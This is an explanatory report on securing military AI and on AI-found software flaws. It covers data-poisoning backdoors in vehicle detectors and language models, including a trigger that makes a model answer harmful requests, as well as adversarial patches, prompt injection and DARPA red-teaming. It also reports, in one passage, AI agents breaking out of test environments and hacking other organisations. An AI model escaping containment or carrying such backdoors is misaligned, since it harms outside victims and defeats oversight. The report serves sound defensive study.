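# Securing military and intelligence AI, and using AI to find and fix software flaws

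## Software flaws, AI models and national security networks: the background

Computer security means stopping people from making a system do things its owner did not allow. Armed forces and intelligence agencies have long secured their weapons, radios and databases. They now also have to secure AI programs that learned from data how to do tasks such as spotting a tank in a photograph or summarising a foreign newspaper. An opponent can attack these programs in ways that have no real counterpart in older software. Meanwhile, AI models have become very good at finding errors in ordinary software, including the software that military networks run on, and they find those errors faster than people repair them.

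### The life of one flaw

A vulnerability, or flaw, is an error in software or its configuration that an attacker could use to do something the owner did not allow. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. A flaw can go unpatched for many years, as one called Copy Fail did. Copy Fail was in Linux, the free operating system that runs most of the world's servers, and it let anyone with a basic account on a machine take full control of that machine.

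According to The Record, in *Nearly every Linux system built since 2017 vulnerable to 'Copy Fail' flaw*, Copy Fail resulted from three changes that Linux developers made in 2011, 2015 and 2017, each unremarkable alone. From 2017 until the spring of 2026 it was a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't know about and so haven't patched. The term covers both a flaw that no one has noticed and one that a spy agency has secretly used for years, and the maintainers can't tell these cases apart.

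Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security company Theori, found the flaw with help from the company's AI scanner. Lee had an idea about how Linux's encryption code handles file data held in memory, then ran the scanner on that code, which took about an hour, SC Media reported. Confirming a suspected flaw requires at least a proof of vulnerability, which is an input that makes the program fail. Theori had stronger proof in the form of an exploit, a working method or program that uses a flaw to cause harm or gain access.

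Theori privately reported the flaw to the Linux security team on 23 March 2026, and the developers committed a patch on 1 April. The flaw received its number in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, on 22 April, and Theori announced it publicly on 29 April, according to the timeline in UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026). Security researchers call this practice coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainer first and publishes only after a patch or a deadline.

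Linux's developers patched the flaw nine days after it was reported, but most users get Linux from distributors such as Ubuntu, SUSE and Red Hat, who package it and send out updates. On 30 April, with an exploit already public, CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, warned in *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel ("Copy Fail")* (2026) that no distributor had shipped the fix. CyberScoop, however, reported in *‘Copy Fail’ is a real Linux security crisis wrapped in AI slop* that the major distributors had released patches before the announcement. CERT-EU's account is probably more reliable, since it listed the distributors by name (though it gave Red Hat's status as "unknown") and The Record also reported that patches reached users only that Thursday.

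By then Copy Fail had become a known but unpatched flaw, meaning one that the maintainers know about and may have fixed but that remains on machines running the old code. Such a flaw can be more dangerous than a zero-day, because anyone can read the changes to Linux's code, and a careful reader can learn from a patch where the flaw was. On 1 May the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added Copy Fail to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security noted in *Vulnerability Affecting Linux* (2026). The Canadian agency also advised a reboot after the update, because a patch on the disk does not always protect a system that is already running. The damage was limited because an attacker first needed a foothold on the machine, as a researcher at the security firm Rapid7 told CyberScoop.

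Patching, the last step, is typically slow. *Verizon DBIR* (Help Net Security, 2026) summarises the telecoms company Verizon's yearly study of data breaches, which found that organisations took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32 the year before. They had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list, down from 38%. Verizon blames the number of flaws for the decline. The data end in October 2025, before the surge in AI-assisted discovery.

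Attackers, by contrast, have become faster. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* puts the average time between a patch's release and the first attack at 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates minus seven days for 2025. A negative number means that the attacks began before the patch came out. One can't simply subtract one set of figures from the other, because they cover different flaws, but both trends are getting worse.

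### Fuzzers, sanitizers and agents

The CVE catalogue grew by nearly 50,000 entries in 2025, after some 40,000 in 2024, according to *FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026). One of the most productive ways to find software flaws is fuzzing, which is running a program on very many generated inputs and watching for crashes. A modern fuzzer takes a valid input, such as an image file, alters a few bytes, and records which parts of the program run. If the altered file reaches code that no earlier file reached, the fuzzer keeps it and alters it again. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this around the clock for more than 1,000 open-source projects.

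However, crashes alone are a poor signal, because a C or C++ program that writes 120 bytes into space reserved for 100 often keeps running with damaged memory. Memory errors make up about 70% of the security flaws in C and C++ code, according to the Microsoft and Google studies that Sheng and colleagues cite. Developers can catch these errors with a sanitizer, a set of checks built into the program when it is compiled. As *Hyperfuzzing* (2023) explains, the sanitizer stops the program at the first illegal memory access, so the fuzzer can detect the error, and prints a record of where it happened.

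The best-known sanitizer, AddressSanitizer, keeps a map of which memory addresses are valid and checks it before each access. According to *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), it slows a program by 73% on average and catches many illegal accesses, but not all.

The sanitizer's results don't depend on human opinion. Sheng and colleagues use them to define vulnerability: a place in a program is vulnerable if and only if some input makes the sanitizer report a crash at exactly that place on every run. This definition excludes false reports, but it also excludes many real flaws. For example, a program that fails to ask for a password still reads and writes only memory it is allowed to use, so it doesn't crash. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security classifies Copy Fail as an improper transfer of resources between security domains. That is not obviously a memory-bounds error,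 and a standard sanitizer might well have missed it.

Fuzzers also have a weakness, because they alter inputs without regard to what the program is for. Suppose a file format includes a checksum, a number computed from the rest of the file. Nearly every random change makes the checksum wrong, so the program rejects the file before the fuzzer can reach the code that runs after the check.

Here a language model helps, because it can work with the meaning of code. The useful form is an agent: an AI model that uses tools and takes several steps towards a goal on its own. Sheng and colleagues built a system of several agents with separate jobs. It first divides a program into features, such as the part of an image library that parses a file's header. It then examines one function at a time, since a model that receives many at once tends to dwell on some and overlook others, and writes down each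 place that looks wrong. (It describes the place in words. Language models often invent line numbers.)

In their example, a function in libpng, a library for PNG images, may copy a row of pixels into a reserved space without checking that the row fits. The system next traces how data reach that function and looks for an earlier check that would rule out the overflow. If an overflow still seems possible, the system crafts a PNG file with an oversized row and runs the program with a sanitizer on to see whether it crashes. A fuzzer helps with this last step.

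The guess is often wrong, but a crash confirms it when it is right. Using models from late 2025, the system found 36 of the 40 flaws in a test set from a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It also found 29 zero-days in 12 open-source projects, and the maintainers confirmed and fixed all 29. Stronger models have followed, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

### What armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for

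Three uses matter most for what follows. The one in large-scale use the longest is recognising objects in imagery. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Maven's models mark vehicles, buildings and other objects for a person to check. Such a model learns from many thousands of pictures that people have labelled, and the quality of those pictures and labels limits its accuracy.

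Intelligence agencies began using AI to analyse documents when language models arrived. By 2024, thousands of analysts across the US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a tool the CIA built, to summarise public and commercially available material and ask follow-up questions about it.

Defenders also use AI to search network traffic records for signs of an intruder. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes defenders using generative AI to go through large amounts of network information quickly and to look for vulnerabilities in source code. The US Army has AI agents to defend its own networks.

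In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, stress that an AI model in service is one software component in a system that also includes sensors, storage and other programs. An attacker who can already get into that system will often find it easier to tamper with the model's files or data feed than to calculate an input that fools the model.

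### National security systems and isolated networks

US law puts many of these computers in a separate category, national security systems. These are government systems, run by an agency or its contractor, that are used for intelligence, cryptology, military command or weapons, are critical to a military or intelligence mission, or handle classified information. Routine payroll and personnel systems do not count, even at the Pentagon.

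Who can order a fix depends on whether a system is classed as a national security system. When CISA listed Copy Fail, it set a deadline of 15 May for installing the fix, but CyberInsider (2026) notes that the deadline formally bound only federal civilian agencies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) has comparable power over national security systems. The NSA also breaks into foreign systems to collect intelligence.

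A classified network carries secret information, and its owners keep it apart from the internet. The main American ones are the Pentagon's SIPRNet, for material up to the secret level, and JWICS, for top secret material. Staff bring data in through guarded gateways or on approved disks. Some systems have no connection to any outside network. Isolation keeps out most casual attackers, but in 2008 a USB stick in a military laptop in the Middle East carried a worm onto the classified networks of US Central Command.

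Isolation also makes repair slow. An ordinary laptop downloads its patches overnight, but on an isolated network somebody has to carry the patch in, test it against everything else that runs there and get formal approval. People are reluctant to install updates where a failure could take down a command post. Weapons stay in service for decades and keep the software that came with them. A US Air Force system for sending orders to nuclear forces used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019.

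Much of the software is also custom-built, because civilians have no use for products such as missile-warning displays, and the contractor who wrote it may have moved on or closed. Thousands of outsiders can read Linux's code, yet the Copy Fail flaw remained in it for almost nine years. Code that only a few dozen people have seen has had much less scrutiny. An AI model that can read such code is therefore attractive to the code's owners, and alarming if anyone else can use it for that purpose.

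### Four ways to attack an AI system

Patches and isolation deal with errors in code, but a model can also fail because of what it learned or what it reads, even when the code has no errors. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), maintains the usual vocabulary for attacks that cause such failures. In practice, these attacks differ mainly in what the attacker needs access to.

Data poisoning is tampering with the data a model learns from so that it later behaves as the attacker wants. Often the attacker plants a trigger, a pattern that sets off the bad behaviour, and the model works normally when the trigger is absent. In an experiment that Smith and Ingram reproduce, a model mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign whenever the sign bore a small yellow square. The attacker must control part of the training data and, if there is a trigger, have a way to present it to the finished model.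 NIST considers poisoning difficult in practice, and documented cases mostly involve systems that kept learning from the public, such as Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016. Dutch researchers have tried poisoning a detector of military vehicles.

An evasion attack changes a model's input so that the model gets it wrong, without tampering with the model itself. In the classic demonstration, noise too faint for a person to see caused a model to label a picture of a school bus an "ostrich". The attacker needs control over the input, which an army already has in part because it controls how its own vehicles look from above. The attacker must also know how the model works, be able to query it, or have a similar model to practise on.

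Prompt injection is an attack on language models in which the attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, so that the model follows them. The attacker needs either direct access to the model as a user or, in the indirect version, just the ability to place a document or web page where the model will read it. The indirect version is a problem for intelligence agencies because their job involves reading what opponents write.

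Theft and extraction target the model itself. A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone who has them can run it. Stealing the weights requires access to the computers that store them, through a break-in or an insider. For extraction, an attacker needs only permission to send the model questions, and uses the answers to build an imitation. NIST cites work showing that extraction cannot produce an exact copy and that even an equivalent one can be prohibitively hard to compute. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, note that attackers can still use a rough copy to prepare deceptive inputs for the original.

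An isolated network protects against some of these four threats better than others. It shuts out most strangers who would query the model or steal its weights. It does much less about poisoned pictures in the training set or a planted sentence in a captured document, because staff bring those in. Buyers cannot ask for a guarantee either. NIST writes that the widely used learning methods have no security proofs of the kind that cryptographers can sometimes give, so the evidence for most defences is that they worked in tests. GAO adds that there are no widely accepted criteria for assessing generative AI's offensive or defensive abilities. This leaves open whether armed forces and intelligence agencies can trust the AI they use, and what evidence would justify that trust.

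The other question is who controls knowledge of the flaws that AI finds, and who decides when to tell everyone else. When a model finds a zero-day, whoever runs the model knows about it before the software's maintainers do. The operator may be a company, a criminal group or an agency like the NSA, which has reasons both to get the flaw fixed and to keep it for spying.

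## Poisoned training data in a military vehicle detector: a Dutch experiment

Pictures of enemy tanks are scarce and take a long time to label, so armed forces rarely build an image detector from scratch. Developers often start with a model that somebody else trained on public photographs, then train it further on a smaller collection of their own. Anyone who can tamper with either set of pictures can affect how the finished detector behaves. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at TNO, a Dutch research institute, tested how well such an attack works on pictures of military vehicles and built a tool for finding the doctored pictures. The attack worked rather badly, and much of its apparent success may have had nothing to do with the trigger added to those pictures.

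### The attacker's plan

An object detector draws a box around each thing it finds and labels it, for example as "tank". The TNO team used a version of an existing attack called BadDet, which targets the labels.

The attacker secretly gains access to the training pictures and adds a small square patch to a share r of them. The attacker also changes the labels in those pictures to a chosen class, here "military truck", so a picture of a tank with the patch teaches the model to answer "truck". The army trains its detector on the pictures without knowing about the tampering. Later the attacker prints the patch and fixes it to real tanks, hoping that the detector will report them as trucks.

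Many published attacks use noise too faint for a person to see. To set off such a trigger, the attacker must add the noise after the camera has taken the picture, and Liezenga and colleagues assume that military security would prevent this. An attacker who uses a printed square needs no access to the army's computers at that stage. A person could easily spot the square in a training picture, but the researchers assume that nobody checks a very large public collection by hand.

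They blended the patch into each picture so that a little of the background showed through. For every pixel under the patch, the new value is

(1 − α)x + αp

where x is the original value, p is the patch's value and α is 0.8. On the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), a dark pixel of 50 under a bright patch pixel of 200 becomes 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 200 = 170. The transparency roughly imitates the effect of lighting and partial obstruction, and it makes the patch slightly harder to notice.

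The team made its own dataset, MilCivVeh, because public collections of military pictures are scarce. It contains 1,456 images from online sources, with 2,438 labelled objects in three classes: civilian car, military truck and military tank. The vehicles are unrealistically large in the frame, and most of the pictures were taken from ground level, whereas a drone would see them from above. The researchers took two detectors from the widely used YOLO family, YOLOv3 and the newer YOLOv10, and trained them further on poisoned versions of the dataset. They tried nine patch sizes, from 10 to 50 pixels wide.

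### What the poisoned detectors did

The attack success rate is the share of test pictures with the patch in which the detector wrongly gives the attacker's label. The F1 score measures ordinary performance by combining precision (how many of the detector's reports are right) with recall (how many of the real objects it reports), and a perfect score is 100. The team measured F1 on clean pictures because an army would normally test with those. An attacker wants a high success rate and an F1 score that hardly changes.

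| Detector | Share of training images poisoned | F1 on clean images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0% | 94.2 | – |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 77.4 to 86.0 | 17.3% to 28.9% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 62.0 to 75.1 | 35.0% to 52.2% |
| YOLOv10 | 0% | 94.9 | – |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 87.9 to 92.2 | 5.2% to 10.0% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 79.9 to 86.1 | 17.3% to 39.4% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 64.6 to 76.7 | 37.1% to 49.5% |

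The ranges cover the nine patch sizes. The attacker's best result was 52.2%, against YOLOv3 with 40% of the images poisoned and a 50-pixel patch. In that case, the F1 score on clean images fell from 94.2 to 71.5. BadDet had reported better results for the attacker with 30% poisoning, 48.5% and 75.7% on two large public collections of everyday photographs.

An army would probably notice damage on this scale. A detector that makes so many mistakes on clean pictures should fail its acceptance test, and anyone who checked a few dozen training labels would find many wrong. But the developers wouldn't have the figure of 94.2 to compare with, so they might just conclude that their model was mediocre. The acceptance test also depends on pictures that the attacker hasn't touched. If the developers set aside part of the poisoned collection for testing, those pictures have the same patches and false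 labels, and the test counts the detector as correct when it reproduces those labels.

A more basic problem is that the success rate includes mistakes the patch didn't cause. Suppose the attacker relabelled 40% of the pictures as trucks but added no patches. A model trained on that collection would call many tanks trucks, with or without a patch. Each of these mistakes would still count as a success for the attacker if the test picture had a patch anywhere in it.

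Liezenga and colleagues found signs of this. Their detectors often called vehicles trucks at least as frequently in clean pictures as in patched ones. They added the 20% tests on YOLOv10 to separate the two effects, and the success rate dropped to 10% or less. How much the patch contributed is still an open question. Training a detector on the same false labels without any patches, then comparing the two, could answer it. If the patch adds nothing, the opponent has made the detector worse but can't trigger the errors at a chosen moment.

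The experiment also differs from the battlefield plan because the team added the patch digitally, in the top-left corner of the picture and away from the vehicle. The results therefore don't show whether a printed patch on a tank's hull would work.

The TNO team still concludes, cautiously, that such attacks could threaten military detectors. Its stronger argument is about "clean-label" attacks, which subtly alter the pictures but leave the labels correct, and which need a smaller share of the data. Researchers have so far developed these attacks mainly for simpler models that give one label to a whole picture. If someone adapts them to object detectors, checking the labels will no longer help.

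### AutoDetect, the proposed defence

AutoDetect searches the training pictures before anyone trains on them, so it works with any detector. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a picture into a much shorter code and then rebuilds the picture from it. The team trained its autoencoder on MS COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs. An autoencoder gets good at rebuilding the kinds of things in its training pictures but does worse on anything unusual, such as a garish square in the middle of a field.

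AutoDetect measures how far each pixel in the rebuilt picture is from the original. It then slides a window of 25 by 25 pixels across the picture, one pixel at a time, and calculates the mean error inside it. The researchers call each window position a slice. A picture of 320 by 320 pixels has 296 × 296 slices, or 87,616.

The software also needs a baseline for normal errors. It collects all the slice errors from a small set of clean pictures, 99 for MilCivVeh, which a person could check by hand, and fits a normal distribution (a bell curve) to them. When a new picture arrives, AutoDetect finds where the picture's largest slice error falls on the curve and flags the picture as poisoned if that error is above a chosen percentile. The researchers recommend a threshold of at least 0.95, the 95th percentile.

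AutoDetect reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.941 on the military set. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned picture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. PAD, an existing method for finding patches, scored 0.902 on the same pictures, and PaDiM, which was designed to spot defects in factory products, scored 0.538. AutoDetect's lead over PAD was much larger on the two civilian collections, where AutoDetect scored 0.965 and 0.970.

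An AUROC of 0.941 doesn't tell an army how many clean pictures it would have to check or throw away. That depends on the threshold, and the TNO team gives no false-alarm rate for the military set at the threshold it recommends. Half the test pictures were poisoned, too, which makes the job look easier than it might be. Imagine a collection of 10,000 pictures with 100 poisoned ones, and a threshold that catches 90% of the poisoned pictures and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones. The software would flag 90 poisoned pictures and 990 clean ones. (With 30% of the collection poisoned, as BadDet requires, false alarms would matter much less.)

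AutoDetect's threshold should flag nearly every clean picture. The method compares the largest error in a picture with the 95th percentile of errors from single clean slices. About 5% of clean slices should exceed that threshold, or some 4,400 in an average picture, and one is enough for the picture to be flagged. Neighbouring slices overlap and have similar errors, but this doesn't solve the problem. A picture has room for 144 slices that don't overlap, and if their errors were independent, a clean picture would pass with a probability of 0.95 to the power of 144, less than one in a thousand.

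Yet the team reports 95% accuracy at this threshold on VOC2007, one of the civilian collections. Half of those pictures were clean, so AutoDetect wrongly flagged at most 10% of the clean ones. Perhaps large errors cluster in a few cluttered pictures, or perhaps the team's program differs slightly from the published description. Comparing each picture's largest error with the largest errors of other clean pictures would fix the problem. The AUROC is unaffected either way because it depends only on how the pictures rank against each other.

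Small patches are a more practical weakness. With the standard 25-pixel slices, AutoDetect's AUROC on MS COCO was 0.503 for a 10-pixel patch and 0.527 for a 15-pixel patch, hardly better than guessing. In the team's attack tests with 30% poisoning, the highest success rates came from a 10-pixel patch against YOLOv10 and a 15-pixel patch against YOLOv3. Liezenga and colleagues nevertheless doubt that such small patches can do much harm, and mislabelling may also explain these results. The team has yet to remove the flagged pictures, retrain the detector and see whether it recovers, which is the test that would matter most to a user.

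### When a few hundred documents are enough

Work on language models suggests that poisoning can require far less than 30% of the training data. If it always required that much, it would be a minor threat. In October 2025, researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest experiment of this kind up to then, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, or weights.

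The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens, the word fragments that language models process and generate. The researchers wanted the model to learn to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and normal text otherwise.

The researchers measured this using perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, with perplexity increasing by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

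A fixed count of poisoned documents is more worrying than a fixed share because larger models train on more text, in this study about 20 tokens for each parameter. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, which trained on 260 billion tokens, that share would be about 155,000 documents of the length used here. An attacker who needed a fixed share would have to plant more documents as models grew. If 250 documents are enough at any size, the attack gets no harder, while the developer collects text from more places where someone could plant them.

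Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model on selected examples of how to behave. They taught Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. This experiment is probably the closest parallel to an army adapting a commercial model with its own documents.

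The study has important limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and an attacker may need many more documents to teach a model something complicated, such as sabotaging one kind of task. The researchers didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the safety training that commercial models go through afterwards. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The largest commercial models also have far more than 13 billion parameters.

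It's unclear whether the finding carries over to image detectors. The TNO team varied the share of poisoned pictures in a single small collection, so its results can't separate the effect of the share from that of the count. The absolute numbers in the two studies are not far apart, since 30% of 1,456 pictures is at most 437. The Dutch attack was so visible because there were few clean pictures to hide the poisoned ones among. To settle the question, somebody would need to repeat the experiment with a few hundred poisoned pictures in a collection of a million.

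US law now requires the Pentagon to address poisoning, among other risks. If a finished model looks things up in reference texts, an attacker who can alter those texts may not need the training data.

### Patches that work without poisoning

An attacker who can't reach the training data can still try evasion, but has to calculate the evasion patch. A poisoning trigger can be almost any pattern, because the model learns to respond to it.

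Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, did this for a YOLOv3 detector that finds cars from above. They placed a digital patch on or around the car in many aerial pictures and repeatedly adjusted its colours to make this quantity smaller:

L = max(S) + 0.01 × NPS + 2.5 × TV

S is the detector's confidence that a box contains an object. The formula uses the maximum because a single confident box is enough for the car to be detected. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. TV, total variation, penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels and so keeps the pattern smooth.

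Woo and Lee then printed the patches and photographed them from the air. In simulation, strips laid around the car worked best and cut the detector's confidence by 85.5% on average. Outdoors, a patch of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roof worked better and left the detector with roughly 20% to 34% of its normal confidence. An attacker who relied on the simulation would have chosen the wrong placement. The experiment assumed that the attacker knows everything about the detector, including its weights.

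Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) report a less favourable result for attackers in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. They measured which colours their printer could produce and calculated patches using only those. They also allowed for altitude. Each image pixel covered 5.6 centimetres of ground, so a decal two metres wide was only about 36 pixels across, and the camera blurred away any finer detail.

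Shrestha and colleagues' most useful step was to compare each patch with a control decal of the same size, since any large sticker on a roof changes the model's input. In simulation, the patches beat the control by no more than 2.6 percentage points on any of the four object detectors. The patches did better against some models that label every pixel of an image. The researchers detected no effect with real printed decals, but the test was too small to rule out the 12.1% success rate predicted by the simulation, since the true rate could be as high as 13.3%.

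Shrestha and colleagues cite two earlier tests from the air with different results. One team's patches worked on real cars, while another team found the attack much harder in practice than previous work had suggested. Distance seems to matter a great deal. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a street-level test in which a pedestrian wore a patch printed on a sheet of A4 paper. A detector in a car approaching at about 7 km/h recognised the person with more than 90% confidence when the paper was blank, and missed them completely when it had the patch. The demonstration was simple, and a sheet of paper a few metres away fills far more of the picture than a roof decal does from a drone.

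Armies also use radar images, which work at night and through cloud. Paint doesn't help an attacker here, but metal corner reflectors, which bounce a radar signal straight back, do. In simulations in *SAIPAS* (2025), carefully placed reflectors fooled target-recognition models 69.1% of the time on average, against 7.4% for reflectors placed at random. The attacker didn't need to know the radar's viewing direction. The attack wasn't tested in the field for this result, and the experience with printed patches suggests the figure is optimistic.

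### SABER, the Pentagon's attempt to test this in the field

Almost all the evidence so far comes from work done on computers, in car parks or with public photographs. According to DARPA's *SABER* programme page, no one has practically demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, and the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". SABER, short for Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, is meant to address this by building a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses.

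*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), the programme manager's presentation to possible bidders, sets out a 24-month plan with two exercises. In the first, the red team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle on rough terrain. In the second, it tries to make an autonomous drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. The plan lists eight points of attack, including the surroundings where training data are collected, the sensors, the database, the model and a patch or trigger in the field. The red team may break into a system by ordinary hacking or electronic warfare, as long as it uses that access to attack the AI.

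Bastian scores the red team with the formula

R = 1 / (θ<sub>P</sub>P + θ<sub>T</sub>T + θ<sub>C</sub>C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, and the weights θ add up to one. If a vehicle that normally averages 20 km/h averages 10 km/h under attack, P is 0.5. A stronger, quicker or cheaper attack gives a higher R, and the final experiment in each exercise aims for an R 40% above the starting level. For the drone, the presentation uses the mission failure rate as the numerator of P. That would give a better attack a lower score, so presumably the numerator should be the success rate under attack. Academic studies usually leave out time and cost. Including them would lower BadDet's score considerably, because the TNO team found no rule for choosing the patch size, so an attacker would have to find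 a good size by trial and error.

DARPA's SABER programme should eventually provide some evidence on poisoning. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) promises tests of poisoned data pipelines, but does not guarantee that the defending team will retrain its models on the data the red team plants. The programme does not cover language models or work to make the systems more robust, although the red team will share its findings with the defenders.

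BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract for the work in February 2026, as Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. DARPA has published its plans and rules but no test results. The most useful results may never become public, because SABER is classified as Secret and its contractors need DARPA's approval to publish anything.

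## AI agents that defend US Army networks, and how such agents can be attacked

The US Army already uses language models to defend its computer networks, though DARPA's SABER tests leave such models out. AI agents search the networks for intruders every day under human supervision. In a pilot called Project Griffin, the Army wants agents to block attacks themselves because human analysts may be too slow. Such an agent needs the power to disconnect computers from the network. An attacker who fools it could hide a break-in or get it to disconnect the Army's own machines.

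### What the Army uses now

Army Cyber Command runs and defends the Army's networks and attacks opponents' networks. It keeps records of network activity in a platform called Gabriel Nimbus. *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026), an Army account, reports that the platform collected data well, but that soldiers struggled to make sense of so much data quickly. The command therefore added two AI tools. NimbusAI searches the records for likely threats, and soldiers can ask GuardianGPT questions in ordinary English. The soldiers then decide what to do.

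The command's agents do more of the work themselves. In April 2026 the command set up Task Force Lexington, a group of about ten people who build and train agents. Each agent gets a job from the human cyber force, such as data engineer or host analyst (someone who examines individual computers for signs of a break-in). By August the command had 17 "agentic mission elements" at work, some or all of them searching the Pentagon's network daily, as DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* reported. Other agents had acted as attackers in tests. The task force took about 45 days to create and train agents that imitated how people work.

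In October, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said that the task force had "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents. These teams hunt for intruders and help secure networks. According to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), the task force has built the agents, trains them in a sealed-off test environment and gradually lets them onto the Army's real network. It's unclear whether a full team of agents has carried out a mission on that network.

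Eubank also said that an agent could do in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). That would be a huge gain, but without knowing the task or how many mistakes the agent made, it's hard to say how much time would be saved after somebody checked the work.

Eubank says all of this work has a "human in the loop" for now. Strictly, that means a person approves each action before it happens, while a person "on the loop" watches and can step in. Eubank used both terms in August, according to AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*. Ceder describes teams of agents that check in with human teams once a day, which doesn't sound like approval of every action. Perhaps the agents search on their own and people approve whatever follows. A governance board inside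 the command decides which tasks an agent may eventually do unsupervised.

When an agent makes a mistake, staff correct it and it retrains. This is sensible, but continued learning exposes the agent to data poisoning. The risk should be small as long as only the command's own people make corrections.

### What Project Griffin would add

Griffin grew out of an exercise at the Pentagon in early 2026. The Army invited 14 or 15 technology companies (accounts differ). According to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026), a think tank called the Special Competitive Studies Project designed the scenario, a crisis in the Indo-Pacific. The companies had to say how they would respond if an opponent launched thousands of autonomous cyberattacks at once.

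AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats* reports that Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, then picked three projects from about 20 ideas. The first is Griffin. The second would let Panoptic Junction, an existing tool that spots threats, act on them, and the Army is also considering agents that deceive intruders. The third would use agents to assess the security of the Army's network and its suppliers.

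In August, the Army asked companies to propose designs for Griffin's main component, the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node, or IRON. According to Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*, IRON must read alerts from many sources, separate real threats from false alarms, respond automatically and record every action in a service ticket. It would work through security tools the Army already has, such as Microsoft Defender. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* reported that IRON would start with seven kinds of command, from a temporary firewall block to patching a flaw.

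Administrators would set "confidence thresholds" for how sure the system must be before it responds at a given level. They would also have a master kill switch to stop pending actions at the higher levels within seconds, and an undo function. A firewall block is easy to undo, but a patch that crashes an old server is harder to reverse. If the system isolates a computer and an order fails to reach its user as a result, the delay can't be undone.

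In late October 2026, Griffin was still only a plan with two suppliers. More than 100 companies had applied, and the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, a company that builds and connects IT systems. The pilot is worth $2.6 million in total (Harper, 2026, *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*), which is very little by Pentagon standards and should buy a prototype. Pugh has said the agents will respond together with a human operator and may later act alone, which raises unsettled legal and policy questions. But the Army's request already describes IRON as autonomous, so human approval looks like a setting that administrators could relax later.

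The Army has two worries of its own about the project. One is cost, because AI companies usually charge by the token. Wayne Sok, the Army's product manager for defensive cyber warfare, told companies not to offer an attractive pilot and then send an inflated bill. Eubank said token costs are one reason Task Force Lexington avoids the big companies' most advanced models.

The other worry is that agents will increase the attack surface, the places where an attacker can try to get in. "If the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed," Sok said. Several AI companies had recently disclosed that their agents broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations, including one case in which an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sok called this a "reality check" because nobody had intended it, whereas an opponent would be trying to make agents misbehave.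 Eubank said none of the Army's agents had gone beyond its limits so far.

### From a sensor reading to a blocked connection

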